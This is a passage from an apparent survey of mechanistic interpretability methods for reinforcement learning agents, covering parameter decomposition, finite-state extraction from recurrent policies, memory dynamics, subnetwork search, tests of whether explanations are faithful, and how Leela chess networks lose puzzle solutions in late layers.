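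The researchers also removed patterns and tested the agent on 20 mazes. In the final fully connected layer, keeping only one pattern per action preserved a success rate near 100%. In the convolutional layers, two patterns per channel were enough to restore full performance. The second result is unsurprising because each channel multiplies two filters. As the example with *x*₁*x*₂ shows, such a product always consists of two squares, so keeping both patterns keeps the whole channel. Oozeer and colleagues say that this test reveals nothing finer than the whole channel.

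Bilinear layers can therefore work in a reinforcement learning policy, but the explanation so far covers only one detector, not how the policy finds a route through the maze. The analysis doesn't yet follow patterns through several layers. The approach also can't explain an existing network. DRC(3,3), for example, multiplies gates together but squashes their values first, so the exact decomposition doesn't apply.

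### Dividing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary trained network. It splits each weight matrix *W* into simple pieces that add up to the original,

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a small remainder. For an input *x*, a piece detects *v* · *x* and writes that amount in direction *u*. If *v* · *x* is zero, the piece does nothing on that input. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition.

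Many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix. Training favours sets with simple pieces, as few as possible of which are needed on each input. It also favours sets where removing any combination of the unneeded pieces leaves the output almost unchanged. This has to hold for any combination because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a method that tested only their joint removal might call both irrelevant. Removing either one alone changes the score by 5, which shows that the network uses both.

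The earliest version made every piece as large as the whole network, which took too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) described this problem and introduced the smaller pieces shown above. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They added a procedure that searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unneeded pieces, and trained the decomposition to withstand such removals. The result had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were needed for each word or part of a word.

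Bushnaq and colleagues argue that transcoders explain a network with functions of a different form from its own, which makes it hard to predict the effects of editing the weights or using the network on unfamiliar data. Their own method splits the network's actual weights into parts, which can describe attention spread over several heads. With each method trained in its usual way, their decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on the same objectives, although their decomposition held up better when tested on an objective it wasn't trained for.

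The pieces don't yet faithfully account for the whole model. When the researchers kept only the pieces judged to have any importance on each input, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its original training. The search for damaging removals also still succeeds if it runs long enough. After 20 steps, it had moved the model's predictions moderately away from the original, by 0.83 on a standard measure of difference, and after 320 steps it had moved them by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such attacks is necessary, since the attacks can exploit very rare combinations, but they expect much better results are possible.

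Newer versions of the method are meant to need less computation or be easier to interpret. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the pieces that a network uses on a chosen set of inputs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes activations and weights together, so that each piece of the weights connects the features it reads to those it writes. It demonstrates this on a known circuit in a language model.

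These demonstrations use toy models and language models, and no one has yet shown parameter decomposition on a reinforcement learning policy. DRC(3,3) would be a good first case because it is small and researchers already know what many of its weights do. The targeted version could use only the boards on which the network abandons a path. Decomposition might also show what the irregular parts of the plan extension kernels do, which Taufeeque and colleagues' averages do not show.

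## Explaining policies that rely on memory

Most of the methods so far explain an action from what the network computes just before it. They work less well when the action depends on something the agent can no longer see, such as a signal from a minute ago, because the agent has to remember it and can't work it out from the current observation. DRC(3,3) also has a memory, and its long-term path channels store moves for later, but the board stays in view, so the network could in principle work out its plan again at every step.

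A recurrent policy updates its memory *h* from its previous memory and the new observation *x*:

*h*(new) = *F*(*h*(old), *x*)

The network then chooses an action from *h*. The cause of an action may lie many steps back, and the network has rewritten its memory on every step since. An explanation therefore has to describe the rule *F*, which the network applies at every step, as well as the values it produces on one occasion. Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), who present *DRLViz*, a tool for browsing an agent's memory, say this is hard partly because the memory has many dimensions, the dimensions are correlated, and each value depends on earlier ones.

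To explain policies that rely on memory, researchers have converted the network into a small finite-state machine, studied how its memory changes over time, or searched for a few weights that are enough to produce the behaviour.

### A cue and a turn ten steps later

Suppose an agent at the start of a corridor sees a light on its left or right for one step. It then sees only blank walls until it reaches a junction ten steps later, where it gets a reward for turning towards the side the light was on.

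One number of memory, *m*, is enough for this. Let *x* be +1 for a light on the right, −1 for a light on the left and 0 at all other times, and let

*m*(new) = tanh(*w* × *m*(old) + *x*)

At the junction, the agent turns right if *m* is positive and left if it is negative. Here is the memory of two such networks after a light on the right:

| Steps since the light | *w* = 1.5 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
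| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

Both agents turn the correct way after ten steps, and a probe could read the cue from either network's memory. The first network would hold the cue indefinitely, but the second network's memory of it slowly fades. After 40 steps, a little noise could flip the sign of that memory and send the agent the wrong way.

### Turning the network into a finite-state machine

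Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, suspected that the continuous memory of many policies stores only a few discrete facts. If so, one could replace the network with a Moore machine, which has a finite list of states, an action for each state, and a table giving the next state for every combination of state and observation.

1. Run the trained network and record its memory and the features it extracts from each observation.
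2. Train two autoencoders, one for the memory and one for the features. Each squeezes its input through a layer of units that can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, then reconstructs the input.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through these discrete codes. If it now plays worse, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
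4. Run it again and list every transition from one discrete state to another, with the observation that led to it.
5. Merge states and observations that the table gives no reason to keep apart.
6. Let the resulting machine play, and compare its score with the network's.

The researchers first tried this on tasks where they knew the right answer. In one family of tasks, the agent had to identify which of four hidden modes was active. One version required no memory, one required counting steps without useful observations, and one required both memory and observations. The researchers recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 combinations of task and autoencoder size.

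A small error in the codes can make the machine much bigger. One network learned to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, a task for which a machine needs four states. With 16 memory units in the autoencoder, the method found those four states. With 8 units, accuracy fell to 96% and the machine had 115 states even after merging.

Koul and colleagues then studied six Atari games, using networks with 32 recurrent units. For Pong, one autoencoder had 64 memory units and so 3⁶⁴ possible codes, but only 373 occurred in play. After merging, the machine had 3 states and 10 observations and still got a perfect score of 21. The current observation alone determined the next state, so they concluded that the Pong policy needs no memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation, so it played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen.

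The machines did less well on Breakout, where the best one scored 423 and the original network scored 773. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never did. The autoencoders had reconstructed this situation poorly because it was rare in their training data. A machine can therefore choose the right action at nearly every step and still get only about half the score because it misses one rare but necessary action.

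### What merging can hide

For the corridor network with *w* = 1.5, the method should return a good explanation, a machine with five states: waiting for the light, remembering left, remembering right, turning left and turning right. With *w* = 0.9, the memory is harder to discretize because it keeps shrinking. If the codes treated everything below 0.2 as zero, the machine would lose the cue just before the junction. Further training might repair this, but the repaired network could store the cue differently from the original.

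A worse error wouldn't show up in the score. Suppose a third network ignores the junction and turns after counting ten steps from the light, so its memory is in a different state at every step. If every recorded corridor is ten squares long, the table doesn't show what the network would do at a junction after six. The merging step can fill that blank with any value, so it can combine all the counting states for one cue and return the same five-state machine. That machine turns at a junction after six squares, but the network would keep going and walk into the wall.

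Something similar may have happened with Pong. The table for 373 states and 372 observations has about 139,000 entries. The games were deterministic, so a policy that always takes its most likely action sees the same sequence of frames in every game, and most entries would stay blank. The merging method that Koul and colleagues cite is meant for tables with blank entries.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Pong. They kept the large machine and simplified only its diagram, for example by collapsing a run of states with no branches into a single arrow. The simplified diagram kept the decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. One of their Pong machines had 383 states and no decision points.

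After simplification, another Pong machine made only one real choice per round, among three loops of moves. The frames that led to different loops looked almost identical. The researchers traced the choice to a tiny difference in where the ball starts in odd and even rounds. To test whether the choice mattered, they removed branches one at a time, forcing the machine to take the most common branch instead. This left a single loop, and the score was still 21.

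Danesh and colleagues found the same thing in all seven Atari games they studied. One machine for Ms. Pac-Man had 43 decision points, and they could remove every one without lowering its score. They call such a policy a "pruned open-loop policy", because after pruning it plays a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen.

According to one analysis, the Pong policy uses the screen and needs no memory, while according to the other, it can play without the screen. The two findings can be compatible in a deterministic game, because the time determines the frame and, if no frame repeats, the frame determines the time. A policy that looks up each move by frame would then play the same game as one that follows a fixed list of moves. To find out which better describes the network, one would have to disturb the game, perhaps by moving the ball.

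Pruning also reveals only what the network needs to maintain its score. Danesh and colleagues give the example of a driver who chooses between two equally good roads by whether the temperature is odd or even. The driver uses the temperature, but ignoring it would do no harm. An explanation of how the network computes its moves would have to include such a dependence.

In tasks with random starting conditions, the results were more mixed. For CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the researchers got a machine with four states and two decision points, which they could explain clearly. The agent switches between pushing left and right mainly according to how fast the pole is moving, and to a lesser degree its angle. For Lunar Lander, pruning only reduced one machine from 195 decision points to 184. In versions of the Atari games with added randomness, most of the states differed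 from one episode to the next, and the machines weren't easy to analyze.

Danesh and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the discretization is inadequate, or because the network has stored many fixed sequences and matches each new observation to the nearest one. The second explanation would be an important finding about what these networks learn, but we can't tell it from a failure of the method by looking at a long list of unrelated states.

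### Following how the memory moves

A network with *n* units of memory can also be treated as a point moving in an *n*-dimensional space. Researchers who take this view usually begin by looking for fixed points, where the memory stays put as long as the input doesn't change:

*h*\* = *F*(*h*\*, *x*)

They then ask what happens to a small disturbance near such a point. To a good approximation, each step multiplies the disturbance by a matrix *J*, the Jacobian, whose entries say how much each unit's new value changes when each unit's old value does. In the directions called eigenvectors, this amounts to multiplying by a single number λ, the eigenvalue. If λ is between −1 and 1, the disturbance fades, over roughly

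τ = |1 / ln|λ||

steps. If λ is greater than 1, it grows. The last step is to work out what the slow or growing directions store. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) does something related by rewriting the memory in terms of directions that each stand for a remembered variable.

The corridor network with *w* = 1.5 has stable fixed points at 0.86 and −0.86, one for each cue, and an unstable one at 0. The network stores the cue when the light pushes the memory to one side of zero and the update rule then moves it to the fixed point on that side.

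The timescale τ measures how quickly the memory recovers from a small push, so a short τ could be mistaken for a short memory. At the fixed point 0.86, λ is about 0.39 and τ is about 1 step, but the network remembers the cue indefinitely, and the quick recovery makes this memory reliable. With *w* = 0.9, the memory fades but lasts long enough, and the τ of 9.5 steps describes it fairly well. A researcher who looked only at fixed points might miss this memory, because the only fixed point is 0.

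*Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) studies a much harder memory task, in which a simulated insect must find the source of a smell carried by the wind. The smell arrives in scattered puffs, and in some episodes the wind changes direction about every three seconds. At each step, the insect receives only the two components of the wind velocity and the smell at its own position, and decides how far to turn and how fast to move.

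The network had 64 recurrent units with no gates, so its update rule was

*h*(new) = tanh(*W*ₕ *h*(old) + *W*ₓ *x* + *b*)

The researchers trained 14 such networks by reinforcement learning and analyzed the five that found the source most often. These agents moved upwind or skimmed the plume's edge while they kept detecting the smell. After about half a second without it, they made large sideways movements. After more than a second or so, they usually circled or swung back and forth.

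Five to eight directions accounted for 90% of the variation in the 64-dimensional memory. The memory contained the agent's heading and the time since it last met the smell. A linear fit also recovered running averages of the smell's strength over about 0.3 seconds (*R*² = 0.91) and of how often the agent had met the smell over about 1.9 seconds (*R*² = 0.59). None of these is available from the current observation.

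Giving a separate classifier these remembered quantities as well as the current observation raised its accuracy in predicting the agents' actions by 10% to 18%. This suggests that the quantities matter to the policy, but without an intervention we can't tell whether the policy uses them in this form.

Singh and colleagues looked for fixed points and found none. In four of the five agents, the memory instead moved through a funnel-shaped region during tracking and went round a loop when the agent was lost. This makes sense for a task in which the agent never stops moving. But as a lost agent circles, the wind's direction relative to its body also cycles, so the loop in memory could come from the update rule itself or from the rotating input. Holding the input constant and checking whether the loop continues would distinguish the two.

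The researchers had no fixed points to work from, so they calculated the Jacobian at every step of six episodes, with the input set to zero. For one agent, the five longest timescales averaged 56.5, 13.0, 7.7, 6.8 and 5.8 steps, at 25 steps per second. Information along most of the memory's directions therefore fades within half a second, but along one it lasts more than two seconds. That slow direction may correspond to the 1.9-second average of smell encounters. One could test this by pushing the memory along it and checking whether the agent behaves as if it had encountered the smell more or less often.

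*Reverse engineering recurrent network models reveals mechanisms for location memory*, a poster by Hawes (2024), examines a recurrent model that had to remember a rewarded location. The model used the same low-dimensional structure in several contexts, but the context changed how strongly the animal's speed pushed the memory towards the region for the reward. Hawes and a co-author found the structure in the input weights responsible for this effect and used it to transplant a location memory from one context to another. Such a transplant tests the proposed mechanism much more directly than plotting the memory's path does.

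### Searching for a small subnetwork

The third approach starts from the weights. One common way to run the search is to multiply each weight by a mask value between 0 and 1 and train the mask while leaving the weights alone. Training minimizes

difference from the original behaviour + *c* × sum of the mask values

where *c* sets how hard it tries to remove weights. At the end, the mask values are rounded to 0 or 1, and the weights with a 1 form the subnetwork. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists, among the key assumptions of mechanistic interpretability, that a sparse part of a network carries out its algorithm. A mask search tests whether a sparse part can at least reproduce the behaviour.

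Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, applied a search of this type to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on imagined episodes inside that model. As *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out, its recurrent memory *h* depends on the previous memory, on a random code *z* that summarizes the previous observation, and on the previous action *a*:

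*h*(new) = *f*(*h*(old), *z*(old), *a*(old))

DreamerV3 uses *h* and *z* to predict rewards and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct what it observes. Its memory may therefore hold much information that helps prediction but doesn't affect the action, so it would be useful to find the part that controls behaviour.

Sobotka reports in the abstract that subnetworks with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full task performance. These subnetworks appeared early in training. Sobotka also used them to edit the agent's behaviour by gradient descent, with an average success rate of 90%.

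These claims cover which weights suffice and which ones give control over the agent, but not how the subnetwork stores a memory, when it overwrites one, or how it turns one into an action. Editing can succeed without that knowledge, because gradient descent can find a useful change to 16,000 weights that nobody understands. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's computational graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A mask can pick out such a part, but someone still has to discover what the nodes represent and what passes between them.

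In the corridor network, the search would keep three weights: one from the light to the memory, one from the memory to itself, and one from the memory to the turn. A reader could see at once what those do. But in a subnetwork with thousands of weights, the reader couldn't tell from the mask alone whether the memory settles at a fixed value, fades or counts.

The search could also give the wrong list, because the smallest subnetwork that works may leave out units the network uses. For example, if the network stored the cue in two units and used both, the agent might still turn correctly with only one, and the search would discard the other.

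Sobotka also found that applying the subnetworks as masks to undertrained versions of the agent improved those versions' performance. This may mean that the right weights were already there and the others were interfering. But it also shows that choosing which weights to keep can produce behaviour that the full network didn't have, so part of a working subnetwork's skill could come from the search. Comparing the subnetwork's memory with the full agent's, step by step on the same episodes, would help test this.

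### How little recent work there is

There is little recent work on this problem. The weight-level account of DRC(3,3) is still the most detailed explanation of a recurrent policy, but that policy plays Sokoban, where everything relevant is visible. For continuous control, where actions are amounts rather than choices from a list, the plume study remains one of the fuller accounts of memory. It explains the computation in general terms but doesn't trace it to particular weights.

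Some newer studies look at agents' models of the world instead of their policies. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang used probes and interventions on two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Pong and Breakout. Linear probes could read object positions and the score from both models. This shows what the models represent, but not how an agent would use a remembered position to choose a move.

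Researchers have not yet explained how a modest-sized transformer solves even the delayed-cue task. *a mechanistic interpretability analysis of a gridworld agent* examines a model trained to imitate agents that see an object and must later go to whichever of two places matches it. The post offers an interactive tool and some observations of the model's behaviour, but reports "No well understood circuits (yet)".

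## Judging whether an explanation is faithful and complete

Sobotka found subnetworks that work, but they may not be faithful. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network really does. To judge this, researchers use the explanation to predict what will happen when they change something inside the network.

### Four properties of a circuit

Ideally, a circuit has four properties.

- **Sufficiency:** keeping only the circuit preserves the behaviour.
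- **Necessity:** removing the circuit destroys the behaviour.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, including backups that take over when another part fails.
- **Minimality:** every part of the circuit contributes something.

Suppose an agent turns right at a junction if unit A or unit B is active. Both units store information about the same light. A third unit, C, counts steps but affects nothing.

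| Proposed circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Because A and B each compensate when the other is removed, researchers have to remove parts in combination to find them. As the number of parts grows, there are soon too many combinations to try. The 59 path channels in Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network have 2⁵⁹ subsets, or about 6 × 10¹⁷.

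The result also depends on how the researcher removes a part of the network. Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it never normally has, which can disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Replacing the unit's value with its average, or with its value from another input, is usually less disruptive.

These properties only concern which components matter. A circuit can have all four while the researcher is wrong about what its components compute.

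### An explanation that passes one test and fails another

An interchange intervention gives a component the value it would have on a different input. In neural networks, this is often called activation patching (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). To test a proposed algorithm, the researcher makes the same swap in the network and the algorithm and checks whether their outputs match.

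Suppose an agent sees four lights and should enter a room if an even number of them are on. Its unit P records whether lights 1 and 3 match (both on or both off), its unit Q records whether lights 2 and 4 match, and the agent enters if P and Q agree. A researcher finds the two units but proposes that P compares lights 1 and 2 and Q compares lights 3 and 4. Both algorithms give the right answer for all 16 combinations of lights.

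| | Proposed explanation | Actual network |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, nothing changed | 100% | 100% |
| Success rate, P set to zero | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate, Q set to zero | 50% | 50% |
| All lights off, P's value taken from an input with only lights 1 and 2 on | Enters | Stays out |

The explanation passes the ablation test because removing either unit reduces the agent to guessing, as predicted, but it fails the interchange test in the last row. With all the lights off, P and Q both signal a match and the agent enters. When only lights 1 and 2 are on, they still match, so according to the explanation P's new value should change nothing. But P actually signals a mismatch, because light 1 no longer matches light 3.

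The explanation correctly predicts the agent's move after a swap of P for only half of all input pairs. Researchers call this proportion the interchange intervention accuracy. Comparing the agent's moves on each input after the ablation would also have revealed the error, but a success rate alone does not.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Causal abstraction turns the interchange test into a definition. It needs a map τ that translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and a map ω that translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change *i*,

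τ(result of running the network with *i*) = result of running the algorithm with ω(*i*)

So changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

In the strictest common version, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of units. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, two units in a small network compute max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are zero exactly when *x*₁ = *x*₂, so the pair represents whether the two inputs match, although neither unit does so alone.

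In larger networks, a variable may be encoded along a direction that spans many units. Researchers then often train a rotation of the activations so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces each activation with its value from a random input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is correct, the behaviour should stay the same. In the four-light example, when lights 1 and 2 match, the incorrect explanation allows P's new value to come from any other input on which they match. Light 3 is random in that input, so P's value is wrong half the time and the agent's success rate drops to 50%. With the correct explanation, it would stay at 100%.

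### When the translation does the work

An explanation can pass these tests and still be wrong. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that we can adapt to the four lights. Unit D records whether lights 1 and 2 match, but nothing uses it. Unit E computes the decision from all four lights in one step, and the agent acts on it. No unit compares lights 3 and 4.

We can still define a new variable, "D and E agree", which is true exactly when lights 3 and 4 match. With this variable in place of E, the network fits the researcher's two-step algorithm perfectly, even under interventions. But to make the new variable false, the researcher has to look up D and give E the opposite value. The comparison is then part of the researcher's translation, although according to the explanation the network performs it.

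Even stricter translations may not give a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed that many algorithms can fit the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one algorithm can also match one network in several ways. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

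Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much stronger result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the translation can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

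Roughly, this works because each layer still contains the whole input. A flexible enough translation can recover the input, calculate the algorithm's variable from it, and set the activations to whatever values will produce the predicted output.

The researchers also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. Their first task resembled the four lights but used lists of four numbers. When they allowed only rotations, the algorithm fitted a trained network much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stored its variables. With flexible translations, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so that difference disappeared. A flexible translation still reached more than 80% interchange accuracy on a network with random weights.

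They then tested language models on working out who receives something in a sentence. Only the two larger models had learned the task, yet a flexible translation achieved 100% interchange accuracy on models of every size before any training. A high score was therefore possible even when the network couldn't do the task.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the translation from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The learned translation failed on test sentences with names that weren't in the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalization should be crucial to these analyses. Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to implement a computation, also connect the choice of allowed translations with generalization and prediction.

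### Simple translations can mislead too

Allowing only linear translations isn't enough to solve this problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear translation can connect a direction that distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. In one language model, they found a translation under which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, even though gender doesn't affect verb number in English.

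A more plausible explanation failed in the same way. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do this by representing whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that representation in 27 + 64, which needs a carry, with the one from 18 + 11, which doesn't, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well in two dimensions of the model's activations. But removing both dimensions left the model 98.8% accurate, about the same as removing two random ones.

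Here the explanation passes the interchange test but fails the ablation test, the reverse of the four-lights case. The researchers add that the model might compensate for the missing dimensions, so the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that it doesn't use them.

Makelov and colleagues' illusions require one direction that has no effect on the output and another that normally doesn't vary. In *Parasite Features*, the model can use both directions, but for unrelated purposes, so checking that an edit keeps activations within their normal range won't always reveal the problem. In a reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues disputed how serious the original illusions are, arguing that an edit can be legitimate even if part of it lies in a direction that later components ignore.

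These problems are less likely to affect the explanation of DRC(3,3), because Taufeeque and colleagues labelled and edited the network's own channels without training a mapping to translate them. The risk is greater for probes and sparse features, which use learned directions.

### Checking every step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard that also checks the intermediate steps. The researcher writes the explanation as a program, with one step for each stage of the network. One function converts activations into the program's variables, as a probe does, and another converts them back. The explanation must satisfy four axioms.

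| Axiom | What must agree |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | The program's variables after its first few steps, and the network's translated activations at the same point |
| Component equivalence | The result of one program step that starts from translated activations, and the network's translated activations one stage later |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's usual output, and its output when the program carries out all the steps up to some point |
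| Component replaceability | The network's usual output, and its output when the program carries out one step |

Each agreement must hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted error rate. Researchers can estimate ε by counting disagreements on a set of test inputs.

The axioms about prefixes matter because small errors can add up across steps, which tests of single steps would miss. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 40%.

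Palumbo and colleagues argue that interchange accuracy and causal scrubbing compare outputs without directly checking that the internal steps correspond. In the four-lights case, their first two axioms would reveal the error without any intervention, because on half of the inputs P's value disagrees with whether lights 1 and 2 match.

They applied the standard to an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition and to a new explanation of a small transformer that decides whether logical formulas with ten clauses and five variables can be made true. According to their analysis, the transformer first reads the clauses and then tries the possible assignments of true and false to the variables. They report evidence that both explanations satisfy the axioms.

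The researchers consider the four axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The axioms apply only to a chosen distribution of inputs, so an explanation that passes on small Sokoban boards could fail on larger ones. People also have to judge for themselves whether the program is understandable, so a huge table of inputs and outputs might satisfy the axioms without explaining anything.

A demanding test for DRC(3,3) would be to write the rules for extending and abandoning paths as a program. The program would produce the plan for the first few ticks, and then the network would take over. If the agent still made the same moves, this would be much better evidence for the explanation than the separate edits to channels. Writing the program would also force the researchers to state what their account predicts when two boxes compete for the same route.

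### Reading Leela's choice before the last layer

An explanation can pass every test of a circuit and still not predict the action, because the network can compute an answer and then not use it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found thousands of chess puzzles where this seems to happen in T82, the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues had found look-ahead.

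Their main tool is the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. It passes the activations after a given layer straight to the network's output stage, skipping the remaining layers. The result shows which answer the network would give if it stopped there.

This is easy in most language models because each layer simply adds to a running total. T82 also rescales the total after each addition. With α a constant of about 2.34, each layer computes

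*h*′ = normalize(α*h* + attention(*h*))

*h*(new) = normalize(α*h*′ + MLP(*h*′))

Skipping the later layers altogether would therefore give the output stage activations on the wrong scale. Sandmann and colleagues instead set the later layers' attention and MLP outputs to zero. They kept the normalization steps but removed the constants those steps normally add, then passed all 64 squares to the policy output. Keeping the constants would have changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

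They didn't train a decoder for each layer because such decoders usually learn to match the network's final output, so they would tend to hide any disagreement between that output and a middle layer.

The moves read from the middle layers are much better than random. In a tournament between the layers, the moves read from the input alone earned a rating of 351. The rating was 1,055 after layer 9, 1,670 after layer 13, and 2,268 for the full network. (The 15 layers are numbered 0 to 14.) It rose quickly up to about layer 5, slowly until about layer 10, then quickly again. In one puzzle, the early layers favored simple captures, layer 9 favored checks, and only the final output gave the winning knight sacrifice.

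### Puzzles solved in the middle and lost at the end

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if some middle layer prefers the right move but the final output doesn't. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required the full network, given the correct preceding moves, to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line.

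The forgotten puzzles have a lot in common, which suggests that they aren't just cases where one of the many layers checked happened to prefer the right move. In 87.3% of them, the solution involves a sacrifice, and most of the right first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3%, the network plays a quiet move instead. About 46% of the winning lines end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value output also rates the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose.

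In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranks first after the last attention step, so the final MLP must be what changes the answer.

To find out whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles, the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on them.

- Patching the square where the 3rd move lands again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers.
- Zeroing the attention weight in head L12H12 that connects the 3rd and 1st moves' target squares reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, this one weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights together.
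- A probe predicted the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than they did on solved puzzles. The researchers attribute this to the right move starting with a lower probability.

They also looked at puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the L12H12 weight removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these. So look-ahead clearly operates in the forgotten puzzles as a group, but the experiments don't show that it found the solution in every one. Other heads or simpler heuristics may account for some of the solutions.

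### The shift towards safe play

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, the researchers suspected that its later layers favour safety. To measure this, they used scores from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, for properties such as the safety of a king. For a concept *c*, they calculated

preference = sum over moves of (probability of the move × change in *c* after the move)

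If a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. The early and middle layers put more weight on threatening the opponent and exposing their king, while the later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against it. They calculated how the activations at one layer would have to change to raise the final preference for a concept, averaged this direction over ordinary positions, and added it to the activations or subtracted it. The most effective edit, at layer 13, reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they hadn't used to choose the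 edit.

They had chosen the edit using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, of which the network normally solves 88.6%. With the edit, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, a net gain of 390. Random directions helped much less.

The recoveries are good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but they don't show that steering only lets the network output an answer it had already found. With the same edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Most forgotten puzzles have bold solutions, so an edit that makes the network bolder will often produce the right move whether or not the network has found it through look-ahead. Cutting the L12H12 weight while steering would help distinguish these explanations. If the recovered moves depend on look-ahead, the network should recover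 fewer of them.

The training objective could also have been at fault, because Leela learns to imitate a search, not to solve puzzles. To test this, the researchers ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with its original training settings. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles, so the training target would have strongly favoured the right move if these positions had appeared in training. In 77.5% of the puzzles, the policy read from the second-to-last layer was closer to this target than the final policy.

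The positions probably never appeared in training, and a preference for safety may well be sensible in most positions that did. The last layer also helped on solved puzzles when the researchers ran the full engine, with its search. On forgotten puzzles, the engine found the right moves given enough time, but took longer than it did with the policy from the layer before last.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge three main limits. They don't know how the network implements its preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but ran the interventions on only one. Stockfish's concepts are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents. BT4 may have a similar preference, since Lin and colleagues suggested that it missed a checkmate because of an excessive emphasis on defence.

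Someone who knew only about the look-ahead circuit would wrongly expect Leela to play the winning move in many of these 8,648 puzzles. The account of look-ahead can be correct without fully explaining the move, because it leaves out how the network weighs look-ahead against everything else. In Sokoban, researchers could look for levels where the path channels mark a winning plan but the agent doesn't follow it.

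### Grading the main explanations

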